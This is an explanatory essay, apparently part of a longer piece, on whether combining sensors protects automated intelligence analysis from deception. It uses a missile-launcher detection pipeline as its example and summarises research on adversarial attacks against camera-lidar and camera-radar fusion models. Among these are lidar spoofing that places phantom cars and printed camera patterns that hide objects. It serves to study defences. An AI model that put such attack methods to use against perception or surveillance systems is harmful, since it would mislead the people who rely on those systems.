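# Does combining several sensors protect automated intelligence analysis from deception?

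## How automated analysis combines sources, and what a deceiver can do to it

Intelligence analysis turns information about an adversary, much of it partial and some of it false, into judgments that officials and commanders can act on. Intelligence services seldom base an important judgment on one source. They compare satellite images with intercepted signals, agents' reports and published material, and they now use software for parts of that comparison. Engineers use the term sensor fusion for combining data from several sensors or sources into one estimate or judgment. Its first use is to fill gaps, since clouds block a camera's view and a radio receiver can't detect a vehicle that isn't transmitting. It is disputed whether sensor fusion also protects the analysis from deliberate deception.

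Intelligence services sort their collection methods into disciplines. *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, lists six. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted transmissions, including the emissions of equipment such as radars. Imagery intelligence comes from photographs, radar images and similar pictures. Measurement and signature intelligence comes from the physical properties of an object or event. Human intelligence comes from people, and overt collectors such as military attachés gather most of it. Open-source intelligence comes from publicly available material, and geospatial intelligence combines imagery with other information about places.

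The disciplines on this list overlap. A geospatial product and an imagery report on the same site may rest on the same photograph, so two disciplines are not always two sources. A more useful unit is the channel, which is one route that information takes from the thing observed, through a sensor and processing, to a report used in the analysis. Deception planners use much the same unit. The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Deception* (2024) uses the word "conduit" for a path made up of a sensor, the nodes that pass on or change what it registered, and the links between them.

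### A missile launcher in the pipeline

A mobile missile launcher is a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a missile, and it survives by moving and hiding. Nuclear powers have strong reasons to look for one another's launchers. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, described sharply rising American, Chinese and Russian investment in the search and warned of more dangerous crises as a result. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) summarised an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones, could track launchers in real time even when their crews use deception and concealment.

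The pipeline starts with collection. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the surface through cloud and at night, sweeps a wide area. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* describes using SAR to find a suspicious object and keep watch on it, then using optical satellites to establish whether it is a decoy, a supply vehicle or a launcher. A receiver may meanwhile pick up the crew's radio traffic, and a passer-by may post a photograph of the convoy. If the optical satellites are pointed only where radar has detected something, hiding an object from the radar also keeps those satellites from photographing it.

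The next step is detection, in which a neural network trained on labelled examples draws boxes around candidate objects in each image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. An image can support only modest conclusions at this stage. The defence publisher Janes counted 26 probable launchers for China's DF-26 missile in radar imagery of a Beijing factory yard from 14 December 2024, down from 59 that September. Janes considers it likely that the Chinese rocket force had taken delivery of the missing vehicles, but this is an inference from the lower count, not something the images show.

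The software must then decide which reports concern the same object. Self-driving cars face a similar, well-documented problem, and *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the usual test. The software projects the box drawn around an object in one sensor's data into the other sensor's picture, then divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set threshold, it treats the boxes as one object. A car's sensors sit on one body and measure almost at the same moment, but intelligence reports come from different places, minutes or days apart. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres between satellite passes 24 minutes apart. Matching therefore depends on assumptions about speed, roads and timing. If the software matches reports wrongly, it may attribute a real launcher's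 radio traffic to a nearby decoy, or treat one real launcher as two, each with weak support.

After grouping the reports, the system combines them into a single score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Khan and colleagues point out that every module in a vehicle's pipeline relies on the previous one being correct, so an early error affects the later modules. An early error about the launcher would carry through the analysis in the same way.

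Few services yet run this whole chain without people. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation that wants faster adoption of such technology, reports that computer vision is proven at detecting change against a known baseline and at monitoring objects persistently. It also reports that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to analyse imagery. In practice an automated alert usually goes to an analyst, and analysts have their own weaknesses when combining sources. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer drew on experimental psychology to conclude that people tend to fit conflicting information into what they already think, which generally cancels the risk to a deceiver from channels the deceiver does not control. A contradicting report helps only if the person or system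 combining the evidence gives it weight.

### Three levels of fusion

Designers can merge sources early or late, and that choice determines when a false input can start to affect how the system handles true ones.

Data-level fusion combines raw or lightly processed measurements before any model interprets them, for example by laying radar returns over the pixels of an optical image. The sources therefore influence one another from the first step of interpretation. The measurements must be precisely aligned, which is hard when satellites pass at different times and angles.

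In feature-level fusion, each input first runs through its own network, which converts it into an internal representation, a long list of numbers that encodes shapes, textures and other patterns useful for the task. The model merges these lists before it reaches any conclusion. From the merge onward, the inputs can influence one another, and there are no separate radar and optical conclusions to compare unless the designers add them. The boundary with data-level fusion is blurred in practice. Khan and colleagues recognise only early and late fusion, and their formula for early fusion joins features that separate extractors have already drawn from camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

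Decision-level fusion analyzes each input separately, producing conclusions such as "launcher, 0.8" from the radar and "truck, 0.6" from the optical image, and then applies a rule to combine them. A doctored photograph can change the final result but not the radar detector's output. Khan and colleagues note that an attacker can still deceive the sensors one by one or target the rule that reconciles conflicting outputs. Traditional all-source analysis works in roughly the same way. In the United States, one agency reports on signals, another manages imagery, and analysts combine the products afterwards.

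Where the merge happens matters because machine-learning models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies them. A human observer would often overlook or dismiss the changes. Attackers commonly find them by computing which small alterations most increase the score of the wrong answer. The alterations can be physical, such as the stickers Khan and colleagues cite, which mislead the camera-based object detectors of cars.

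### What agreement between sources is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, if a detector flags 90 of every 100 launchers and 10 of every 100 fuel trucks, and a vehicle must be one or the other, a flag has a likelihood ratio of nine for the claim that the vehicle is a launcher. A report with a ratio of one is worthless as evidence because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

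The ratio depends on what the adversary does as well as on the sensor. If the adversary parks inflatable launchers that the detector flags as often as real ones, a flag no longer helps to tell a launcher from a decoy, even if the detector scored well in tests on real vehicles. Tests without a deceiver don't measure how reliable the detector is against one.

The absence of an expected signal also has a likelihood ratio. SatNews' *Tehran Reconstitutes Air Defense Perimeter Amid Regional Buildup* (February 2026) described satellite images of launchers for the S-300, a Russian-designed air-defence missile, back in position near the Iranian capital, with none of the radars that normally accompany them visible. The trade outlet considered decoys as one possible explanation. How strongly the missing radars suggest that the launchers are fake depends on how often genuine batteries deploy without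 visible radars, for instance because Iran had lost them or was keeping them elsewhere.

Two reports reinforce each other fully only if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report does not help predict the other. Such reports can still agree often. Radar and optical images of a real launcher usually agree because both respond to the launcher. When the reports' errors are unrelated, their likelihood ratios multiply, and two middling reports together make a strong case. Multiplying the ratios when the errors share a cause counts the same evidence twice. Corroboration in the strict sense is support from a second source whose errors do not depend on those of the first.

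### What a deceiver can do

A deceiver has two basic aims: fabricating, which makes the analysis register something absent, and hiding, which makes it miss something present. Sources label these differently. *In the Mind's Eye* (National Academies, 1991), a report on human performance, calls them simulation and dissimulation and counts both as deception. Bruce's *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020) reserves "denial" for measures that impair collection, and "deception" for feeding false, misleading or selectively true information into intelligence channels. His examples of denial include encryption and couriers against signals intelligence, camouflage and activity timed between satellite passes against imagery, and counterintelligence against human sources. In the pipeline, fabricating has to push a score over the alert threshold, while hiding only has to keep it below.

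Most real deceptions mix the two. Libya staged a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta to hide that the plant was still in production. It painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to supply the smoke, and put ambulances on the road. American intelligence first reported the fire as real, but in March 1990 an analyst who had just taken a CIA course on deception worked out that it had been staged.

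A deceiver can intervene in three places. The first is the scene itself, as at Rabta, where the sensors worked correctly and recorded real smoke and real ambulances. Comparing their records exposes such a fraud only if some sensor picks up what the stagers left out. The second is the signal between scene and sensor. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver processes as genuine, such as laser pulses that put phantom objects into a lidar's measurements. Each such trick generally works on one type of sensor. The third is the data after measurement, such as an image file, its time stamp, a database entry or a finished report. Tampering with this data requires access to the system or, for open sources, only an account to post from.

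A U.S. Marine Corps manual also classifies deception by its effect on the victim. Ambiguity-decreasing deception makes an enemy commander certain of a false conclusion, while ambiguity-increasing deception presents several plausible possibilities so that he hesitates or spreads his forces. According to the manual, the first is harder to plan because it requires thorough knowledge of the enemy's intelligence systems. In an automated pipeline, the first produces a high score for a false conclusion, and the second produces many middling scores that don't settle the question. Cross-checking could defeat the first kind and still help a deceiver who wants delay, for example if the system withholds an alert because radar and optical reports conflict.

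Deceptions also differ in how many channels the adversary corrupts. In single-source deception, the adversary falsifies one channel and leaves the others alone. A painted plywood launcher that looks real in photographs but returns the wrong radar echo and emits no radio traffic is an example. In coordinated deception, the adversary falsifies several channels so that they agree on the same false story. For the plywood launcher, this could include adding metal reflectors, a transmitter that imitates a missile crew, and a photograph posted from an apparently local account. Coordinated deception directly undermines conditional independence because the errors in all the channels come from a single plan. Marine Corps doctrine directs planners to synchronise physical, technical and administrative means to mislead several types of sensor at once.

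### The claim in dispute

Suppose an adversary wants an automated system to conclude falsely that a launcher is present, or that none is. The claim at issue is that a system combining several channels will make this mistake less often than one relying on its best single channel, because the reports the adversary has not falsified will contradict those he has. For this to work, some channels must be outside the adversary's control, and the combining step must give weight to the contradictions. There are four positions on when these conditions hold.

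- Corroboration defeats deception: every further independent channel is one more that the adversary must falsify convincingly, a thought that deception planners themselves preserve in a maxim named after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones.
- A fused model is as weak as its most exposed input: when a model merges its inputs before reaching a conclusion, corrupting one of them can be enough to turn the result, as experimenters have shown with models that combine camera and lidar.
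- A capable deceiver controls several channels: states that deceive in earnest prepare a consistent story for all the sensors they expect, so that agreement between sources can strengthen the false conclusion.
- Protection holds up to a limit that can be calculated: given the number of channels and a suitable rule for combining them, a designer can work out how many false ones the system will tolerate, and beyond that number the guarantee lapses.

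## The case that corroboration defeats deception

The physicist R. V. Jones, who handled scientific intelligence for Britain's air staff during the Second World War, gave this position its best-known form. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk at CIA headquarters in October 1993, he compared an intelligence system to a human head. It learns about the world through spies, photographic reconnaissance, electronic interception and other channels, as the head does through sight, sound, smell and touch. One side opens as many channels as it can, hoping the opponent will fail to block some of them. The opponent blocks what he can and tries to send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many channels as possible.

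Jones therefore advised that a service add channels and collect more detail on each, so that a false signal lacks the detail of a genuine one. Almost any transmitter will fool a receiver that registers only that someone is on the air. An imitator has far more to copy if the receiver also records the quirks of the radio set and the habits of its operator.

The CIA had already turned the advice about adding channels into a maxim. According to Bruce, the agency's research office lacked expertise on deception in the late 1970s and hired consultants to study it. Their report on ten maxims, *Deception Maxims* (1980), includes "Jones's Lemma". The first half of the lemma holds that deception becomes more difficult as the victim has more channels available. The second half, about channels that the deceiver controls, favours the opposing case.

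Jones came to the idea partly through practical jokes. *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) dates his essay on the theory of practical joking to 1957 and notes that he carried out telephone pranks himself. He credited the German scientist Carl Bosch with inventing one that convinces the victim that the caller can see him through the telephone. Such hoaxes are easy because the victim can only hear the caller, who doesn't have to fake a face, clothing or surroundings.

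Two wartime examples in the CIA report apply the same reasoning to sensors. Bomber crews dropped clouds of metal strips, now called chaff, whose radar echoes could pass for aircraft. The strips worked best when the defenders relied on radar alone, and on one frequency. A strip reflects most strongly when its length is about half the radar's wavelength, so strips cut for one radar return a weaker echo to a radar on a very different frequency. People can also check by looking and listening, because falling foil doesn't look or sound like a bomber.

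With naval mines, the deceiver is a minesweeper trying to set off the mine harmlessly. If the mine responds to magnetism alone, the minesweeper can tow a device that generates a magnetic field. The most successful mines needed three signals together: the magnetism of the ship's hull, the change in water pressure as it passes, and its noise. A decoy that gives all of these is, in Jones's words, "very like a ship". He argues that each additional signal makes the decoy more expensive, until it costs almost as much as a real ship.

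Barton Whaley, whom Bruce calls America's leading scholar of deception, discussed the same idea under the name "Law of Multiple Sensors" and traced it to Jones's telephone hoaxes. Whaley looked at 46 types of detective work and found that practitioners in all but one used the same general procedures. He concluded that deception can always be detected in theory and often in practice. The theoretical claim is plausible because an imitation must differ from the original somewhere, but this helps a particular service only if one of its sensors can measure that difference and is pointed at the right place.

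American agencies also considered what the adversary knows about the channels. Bruce describes an interagency committee, founded in 1984, that pressed for new, closely held collection programmes. The committee reasoned that Soviet intelligence had learned how existing American systems worked, chiefly from spies and press leaks, and could prepare countermeasures. A deceiver can't deliberately falsify a channel that he doesn't know exists. In the 1990s James Woolsey, then head of the CIA, revived the effort against denial and deception after a period of neglect and invited Jones to the agency to receive an award.

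### What three agreeing reports are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much corroboration should raise confidence in a claim. The analyst starts with the odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each independent report. In a search where one candidate vehicle in a hundred is a missile launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Radar imagery, optical imagery and intercepted radio each cover every vehicle. Each channel flags 90 percent of launchers and mistakenly flags 10 percent of other vehicles, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90/10) and a missing flag has a ratio of one ninth (10/90).

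| Reports on one vehicle | Combined ratio | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| One flag, no other channels | 9 | about 8% |
| Two flags, no third channel | 81 | 45% |
| Three flags | 729 | about 88% |
| Two flags, one channel without a flag | 9 | about 8% |
| One flag, two channels without a flag | 1/9 | about 0.1% |

A vehicle flagged by a single channel is still unlikely to be a launcher, because launchers are rare. Among 10,000 vehicles, the radar flags 90 of the 100 launchers but also 990 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Requiring flags from all three channels leaves about 73 launchers and only about 10 other vehicles.

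Suppose an adversary sets up a decoy that always fools the optical channel but doesn't affect the other two. A service that acted on optical imagery alone would be fooled every time. If the service requires all three channels to flag the decoy, both of the others must also make a mistake, and the probability of that is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 in 100. If the adversary also falsifies the radio traffic, the probability rises to 1 in 10.

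The result depends on using the right ratios. A report from a channel that the adversary fully controls has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing. If he controls one of three channels, flags from all three justify a probability of 45 percent, the same as flags from two channels he doesn't control. If he controls all three, they justify only the original 1 percent. An analyst who doesn't know the channels are compromised will still multiply by 9 for each flag and arrive at 88 percent.

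Occasional falsification does less damage. Suppose the adversary falsifies each channel, independently of the others, for one in ten of the vehicles that are not launchers. A flag then appears on 19 percent of those vehicles instead of 10 percent, and its ratio falls from 9 to about 4.7. Three flags now give a probability of about 52 percent that a vehicle is a launcher, and a fourth flag from a channel of the same quality raises it to about 84 percent. Jones's advice to add channels works well when the adversary falsifies them occasionally and without a common plan.

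Requiring sensors to agree makes fabricating a target harder, but it can make hiding a real one easier. If a real launcher's crew keeps radio silence, the analyst has two flags and one channel without a flag, and the calculated probability drops from 88 to 8 percent. But if crews often keep silent, the missing signal is weak evidence about what the vehicle is, and the correct figure would be closer to 45 percent. Jones's mines have a similar weakness, because a mine that waits for three signals won't fire at a ship that has suppressed one of them.

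### Cases in which a second source helped

Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta is the clearest example of one intelligence discipline explaining what another had found. Libya maintained that the plant made pharmaceuticals. The Los Angeles Times' *Dead Dogs, Surveillance* (1989) recounts that the first satellite pictures, in 1985, puzzled analysts because they showed a large construction project in the desert about 70 miles from Tripoli, with no roads, electricity or ready labour force nearby. Intelligence reports then identified a businessman who was shipping equipment there through front companies and roundabout routes, and whose file linked him to a chemical weapons plant in Iraq. Further pictures focused on the ventilation equipment, which was oversized and unusually sophisticated. Libya's claim about the building did nothing to hide the supplier's record in Iraq.

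The conclusion about Rabta was right. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog, puts the plant's output at 23 tons of mustard gas, and Libya declared a stock of about that size after it renounced its weapons programmes in 2003. The account of how analysts reached that conclusion is less certain, because it comes from a newspaper story published after the Reagan administration had struggled to convince European allies. Arms Control Wonk also notes that American analysts may have been wrong about Tarhuna, a second suspected Libyan site. If so, several sources did not prevent a false alarm there.

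The staged fire at Rabta on 14 March 1990 is harder to interpret. Early accounts from several sources broadly agreed. JTA's *Israel, U.S. Deny Role in Rabta Fire; Unknown Libyan Group Takes Credit* relayed reports that the fire had completely destroyed the plant, along with a claim of responsibility from an unknown opposition group. The Roanoke Times reported on 20 March that Libya's ambassador to Italy spoke of very extensive damage and blamed a member of the plant's technical staff, and that American officials called the plant inoperable. But the same article reported that Spot Image, a French company that sold satellite pictures, said the plant's main structures seemed untouched and the ground showed no traces of a fire.

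American officials changed their position slowly. At the end of March the State Department could not rule out a hoax but still saw "important uncertainties" about the cause and the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Possible Hoax in Chemical Plant Fire* (1990). In June the White House spokesman said a hoax now seemed likely, according to the newspaper's later article *Kadafi Building Chemical Warfare Facility, U.S. Says*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Chemical Facilities* attributes the change to American and French satellite photographs.

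Bruce calls Rabta a "multi-INT" case, meaning that it involved several intelligence disciplines, but the physical clues he lists don't show which discipline exposed the hoax. He credits Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which analysts test rival explanations against the evidence. The public record contains good evidence that pictures contradicted what officials and early reports had claimed, but only weak evidence that a second technical discipline caught what the first had missed.

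Sources also disagree about the purpose of the fire. Bruce writes that production continued at full pace, and diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Despite Its Peace Overtures, Libya Still Tied to Terrorists* (1991) believed that Libya had set the fire to make the plant look out of action. Arms Control Wonk suggests instead that Libya did close the plant in 1990 and used the fire as an excuse for giving in to pressure. On that reading, Libya still staged the fire, but the main impression it gave, that the plant had stopped working, was true.

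A Soviet case shows that exposing a deception doesn't always require a second intelligence discipline. The Soviet Union disguised deep underground command posts at Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, as research facilities. Bruce reports that a US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and comparing changes across ten years of imagery. This supports Jones's advice to examine a single channel in more depth. A disguise that looks convincing in one photograph may fail over ten years of imagery, because activity at the site must also fit the cover story.

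Corroboration can also protect a true report from false suspicion. By December 1943 British intelligence had established that Germany was developing the V-1 flying bomb, and Britain asked the United States for equipment to defend against it. The American chiefs of staff suspected that Germany had planted the evidence to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, to examine Jones's files, and by Jones's account the files convinced him within an hour. The V-1 attacks on London in June 1944 confirmed that the weapon was real. Jones gave his account fifty years later, about a dispute in which he had been right, and he did not say which evidence persuaded Robertson.

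### The deceptions that nobody found

We hear only about the deceptions that someone exposed. If a government successfully disguised a factory and its adversary never found out, that factory isn't on any list of cases. Rabta and the Soviet bunkers therefore show that careful comparison can expose a deception, but not how often it does.

Missing cases distort the count in the other direction too. Agencies have reasons to keep quiet about deceptions they detect, since publicity could reveal their methods or embarrass them. Bruce reports that publishing the Rabta finding was controversial inside the government because it exposed the earlier mistake. Clumsy attempts may leave no record at all, for instance when an analyst quickly dismisses a poor decoy. Harris (1973), in *Countering Strategic Deception*, found no public confirmation that the United States then had a capability to detect and counter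 deception, but warned that the public record was murky.

The cases therefore can't give a success rate for cross-checking. The best broad count, a study of 161 deceptions that Bruce cites, favours the deceivers. The argument that more sensors make more work for a deceiver remains, because it doesn't depend on counting cases. A minesweeper has more work to do against a mine with three sensors than against a mine with one. The known successes don't show how far that extra work deters a government.

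### What has to be true for the argument to work

The calculation with three flags assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors shared a cause, the 88 percent would be too high even without deception.

The argument also assumes that the adversary has limited money, equipment and knowledge of what the other side can observe. The decoy ship needs no cabins or cargo, because it has to match only the signals that the mine measures. An adversary who knows exactly which sensors he faces can likewise imitate only what they measure. In 1998 American agencies completed an estimate of foreign capabilities for denial and deception, which according to Bruce covered ten states. One of its main findings was that growing foreign knowledge of American intelligence was helping those states to defeat collection. Adding a channel therefore helps most while its existence or capabilities remain secret.

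Finally, someone has to notice when sources disagree and find out why. Jones argued in *The Scientific Intelligencer* that a centre must coordinate the different sources. In his CIA talk he said this is difficult because agencies collect by source, such as agents or decrypted messages, but their customers want answers by subject. He also recalled that British government experts on chemical warfare dismissed reports that Germany had a nerve gas, probably because the substances were new to them. A second channel was correct, but the experts' view prevailed. Jones concluded that a service should treat expert opinion as one more channel and investigate it as thoroughly as any other when it conflicts with the rest.

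Analysts can investigate a contradiction without assuming that it proves deception. Bruce describes how James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, overestimated Soviet deception. One Soviet defector, Yuri Nosenko, remained under suspicion for about a decade. The experience made many CIA operations officers hostile to later warnings about deception, including better-founded ones.

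An automated system needs an equivalent of Jones's coordinating centre. If it only averages confidence scores, then scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 produce 0.6, the same result as three scores of 0.6. An analyst who sees only the average has no reason to ask why one channel detected nothing.

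## The case that a fused model is as weak as its most exposed input

A feature-level fusion model merges its inputs before it reaches a conclusion, so an analyst can't inspect a separate confidence score for each input, as they could in a system that averages such scores. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the weak point of such a model is its most vulnerable input. An adversary who can corrupt that input may not need to touch the others.

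The argument has a modest form and a strong form. The modest form is that corrupting one input can change the model's conclusion, even when the other inputs are correct. The strong form is that a fused model under such an attack does no better than a model given only the corrupted input. Many experiments support the modest form, but there is less evidence for the strong form, and some experiments contradict it.

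### How a false input overrides true ones

A much simplified launcher detector might have three inputs: optical imagery, radar imagery and intercepted radio. For each input, a network produces a number that is normally close to +1 if a launcher is present and close to −1 if not. The model adds the three numbers and reports a launcher if the sum is above zero. A real launcher normally gives a sum of about 3. If the optical network makes an ordinary mistake and produces −1, the sum is about 1 and the model still reports the launcher.

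This works because ordinary images produce optical numbers between −1 and +1, but the model doesn't enforce that range. An adversarial example might push the optical number to −4, which makes the sum −2. The model then outputs "no launcher" even though the radar and radio numbers are still correct. Decision-level fusion limits the damage because a separate optical detector's confidence can't go below zero.

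Real models do more than add features together, and some use attention, in which the model calculates from the inputs how much weight to give each part of them. False camera features can then reduce the weight of true lidar features as well as add errors. Cheng and colleagues call the general effect contamination, in which false features from the camera pass through the model's layers into the merged representation and alter the output.

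Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. Developers adjust a model until it makes few errors on recorded examples, and in most recordings all the sensors worked and broadly agree. The model therefore gets little practice at deciding which input to disregard. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, state the problem formally. Call the model f, its inputs x and the correct answer y, and let the loss L measure how wrong an answer is. Training makes the average of L(f(x), y) small over normal data. Resistance to an attack on input i depends on a different quantity, the average of

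max L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y)

Here δ is a change to input i, and x₋ᵢ is the other inputs, which stay fixed. The maximum is taken over every change up to a permitted size. A model can do well on the quantity developers train for but badly on the one that matters under attack. The gap between the two measures the model's sensitivity to the worst-case change to input i.

This weakness can appear even without an adversary. In *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019), Kim and Ghosh found that standard training does not guarantee resistance even to random noise on one source. They concluded that a fusion model needs a special structure and extra training to gain the robustness people expect from several inputs.

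### The first experiments

Most of the early experiments come from research on self-driving cars, where public recordings with synchronised sensors are available. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses sensors closer to those in surveillance work. It tests a model that combines ordinary colour images with thermal images and labels each region of a scene. An attacker with full access to the model could mislead it by altering the data from only one of the two sensors.

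With two inputs, an attack on one leaves the evidence evenly split. Yang and colleagues used three, so that two clean inputs always remained. Their models recognised actions in kitchen videos from pictures, motion and sound; detected road users from a camera image and two depth maps; and classified a speaker's sentiment from face, voice and words. On all three tasks, an attack on any single input could outweigh the two clean ones. In the road test, the attack changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 256.

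Yang and colleagues also provide the best support for the strong form of the argument. They found that a three-input model with one input under attack did not necessarily outperform a single-input model under the same attack. The attacks were digital and used full knowledge of the model, so they show a worst case. The team reduced the weakness by training the merging step to compare the inputs with one another, which suggests that it is not inherent in fusion.

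Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, examined whether it matters which input the adversary corrupts. They tested two models. EPNet is a feature-level fusion model, and the other is a cascade, which uses the camera image to select a region and then searches only the lidar points in that region. They digitally added an object to the roofs of cars in real driving recordings, varying its shape to mislead the lidar and its colours to mislead the camera. They then counted how many previously detected cars each model missed.

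| Object on the roof | Cars missed by the cascade | Cars missed by EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Designed to mislead lidar only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Designed to mislead the camera only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Designed to mislead both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

Against EPNet, the lidar attack hid barely more cars than a plain sphere did, but the camera attack hid nearly half of them. EPNet resembles PointRCNN, an older model that uses only lidar. An earlier team had hidden cars from PointRCNN in 32.3 percent of cases. Adding a camera therefore seems to have made the model much less vulnerable to attacks on lidar, but exposed it to a more effective attack through the camera. The comparison is rough because the 32.3 percent comes from a different experiment with a different object.

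The cascade is weak because the model never searches the lidar data at a spot where the camera stage finds no car. Optical satellites that follow up only on radar detections depend on the radar in the same way.

### A lie that the other sensor can't check

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found evidence for both sides in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested lidar spoofing against three lidar-only models and five that combine lidar with a camera. The attacker could add at most 200 false points to the lidar's three-dimensional picture, could not interfere with the camera and knew nothing about the models.

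The team first spoofed the lidar without accounting for what the camera showed. This made lidar-only models report cars that weren't there, especially at close range. Against three of the fusion models, it generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and against some of them less than 1 percent. The camera image contained no car to match the false points, so the models discarded them. Jones would have predicted this result, which, for this kind of attack, contradicts the strong form of the weakest-input argument.

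EPNet was the exception. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its high rate of false alarms, since nearly 40 percent of its detections were wrong even on unaltered data. Lidar attacks rarely hide cars from EPNet, because it generates many candidate boxes for each car and suppressing them all is hard. Generating so many boxes probably also makes it easier to fabricate a car. How exposed an input is can therefore depend on whether the adversary wants to hide an object or fabricate one.

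The team then placed the false points on the line of sight to a real car, but at a different distance. A single camera records the direction of an object much better than its distance, so the image was consistent with a car at either position. All eight models were vulnerable. In one example, 20 false points led a fusion model to place a car about 7 metres behind its true position, although the real car had produced 238 points.

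The team could create a phantom near almost every target car between 15 and 40 metres away. This result counts a target as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Hiding the real car was harder. In a simulation of more than 75 million attacks, a suitable setting hid about half the cars at 35 metres from every model except EPNet. A test with real equipment confirmed that the team could place false points behind a car and move them, but it did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofer and the target moving.

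The adversary in Hallyburton and colleagues' study falsified only the lidar data, yet the camera did not reveal the deception. The camera worked correctly throughout, and its errors were independent of the lidar's, but it did not measure what the adversary had falsified. Likewise, if a false radio signal suggests that there is a launcher in a closed garage, a satellite photograph of the garage can't show otherwise.

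### Attacking the less important sensor

Cheng and colleagues tested six camera-lidar models on nuScenes, a large public set of driving recordings, and altered only the camera images. They chose the camera because it was the input that should have mattered least. Camera-lidar models get most of their information about position from the lidar, and lidar-only models detect objects much better than camera-only models, so a fused model might be expected to ignore a misleading camera image.

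Two models were sensitive to changes anywhere in the scene, including empty road, so a pattern printed on the road could stop them from detecting nearby objects. Their mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections, fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The other models were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves. When the team put a pattern on a target object, the models' average confidence that the object was there fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

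A pattern on the road made one model miss nearby objects but did not affect another, DeepInteraction. But a pattern on the target itself worked against every model. The lidar data were accurate throughout. Every attack was meant to hide something, and the team needed access to each model's inner workings to design the patterns. They also ran trials in simulation and in the physical world, which they took as evidence that the attacks were practical.

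These results established that the modest form of the argument is true of several advanced models. Later researchers treat it as known. *AdvMTO* (2026), for example, lists camera-only patterns among existing threats to fused models, then attacks camera and lidar together.

### Cameras and radar in 2026

The most recent broad test covers a different pair of sensors, cameras and radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the nuScenes recordings. Two detect objects and three estimate depth, the distance to each point in the scene. The team applied eight disturbances to the camera images and three to the radar data, one sensor at a time. The radar disturbances gave false distances, added false points or removed real ones.

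The table shows results for four of the models. The camera figures are for the strongest Gaussian blur, a uniform softening of the image. The radar figures are for the largest false distances, which did more damage to these models than adding or removing points. Higher detection scores and lower depth errors are better.

| Model and measure | Camera: normal → blurred | Radar: normal → false distances |
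|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.380 → 0.365 |
| CRN, detection score | 0.473 → 0.353 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | 2.04 → 10.53 | 2.04 → 2.31 |
| DORN, depth error | 2.38 → 4.68 | 2.26 → 2.64 |

Some models' starting scores differ between the two sets of tests, so only changes within each column are comparable. Blurring the camera image cut both detection scores by about 25 percent and multiplied one model's depth error by five. False radar distances cut the detection scores by 4 and 8 percent. The fifth model's depth error roughly doubled with the blur and rose by about 20 percent with false radar distances.

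Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use each sensor. A camera image is detailed, while the radar in these recordings returns relatively few points. The detectors usually find possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This filter removes many false radar points, but it also means that radar can do little to recover an object the camera stage has missed.

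A model may resist radar attacks because it makes little use of radar. When the team removed 70 percent of the radar points, CRN's detection score fell only from 0.575 to 0.559. An input that an adversary can delete with so little effect can't provide much corroboration. The most exposed input is then the one the model depends on most, provided that the adversary can reach it. However, Cheng and colleagues' attacks worked through the less informative sensor, so successful attacks don't always require heavy dependence.

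The study is a limited test of deception. Seven of the eight camera disturbances were blurs like those that dirt on a lens or vibration can cause, and the eighth distorted the image with an extra lens. None was designed to produce a particular false conclusion. The team altered only the front camera's images and did not test attacks optimised against the model. The experiments show what happens when one input gets much worse, and a determined adversary might do more damage. However, the disturbances required no knowledge of the model.

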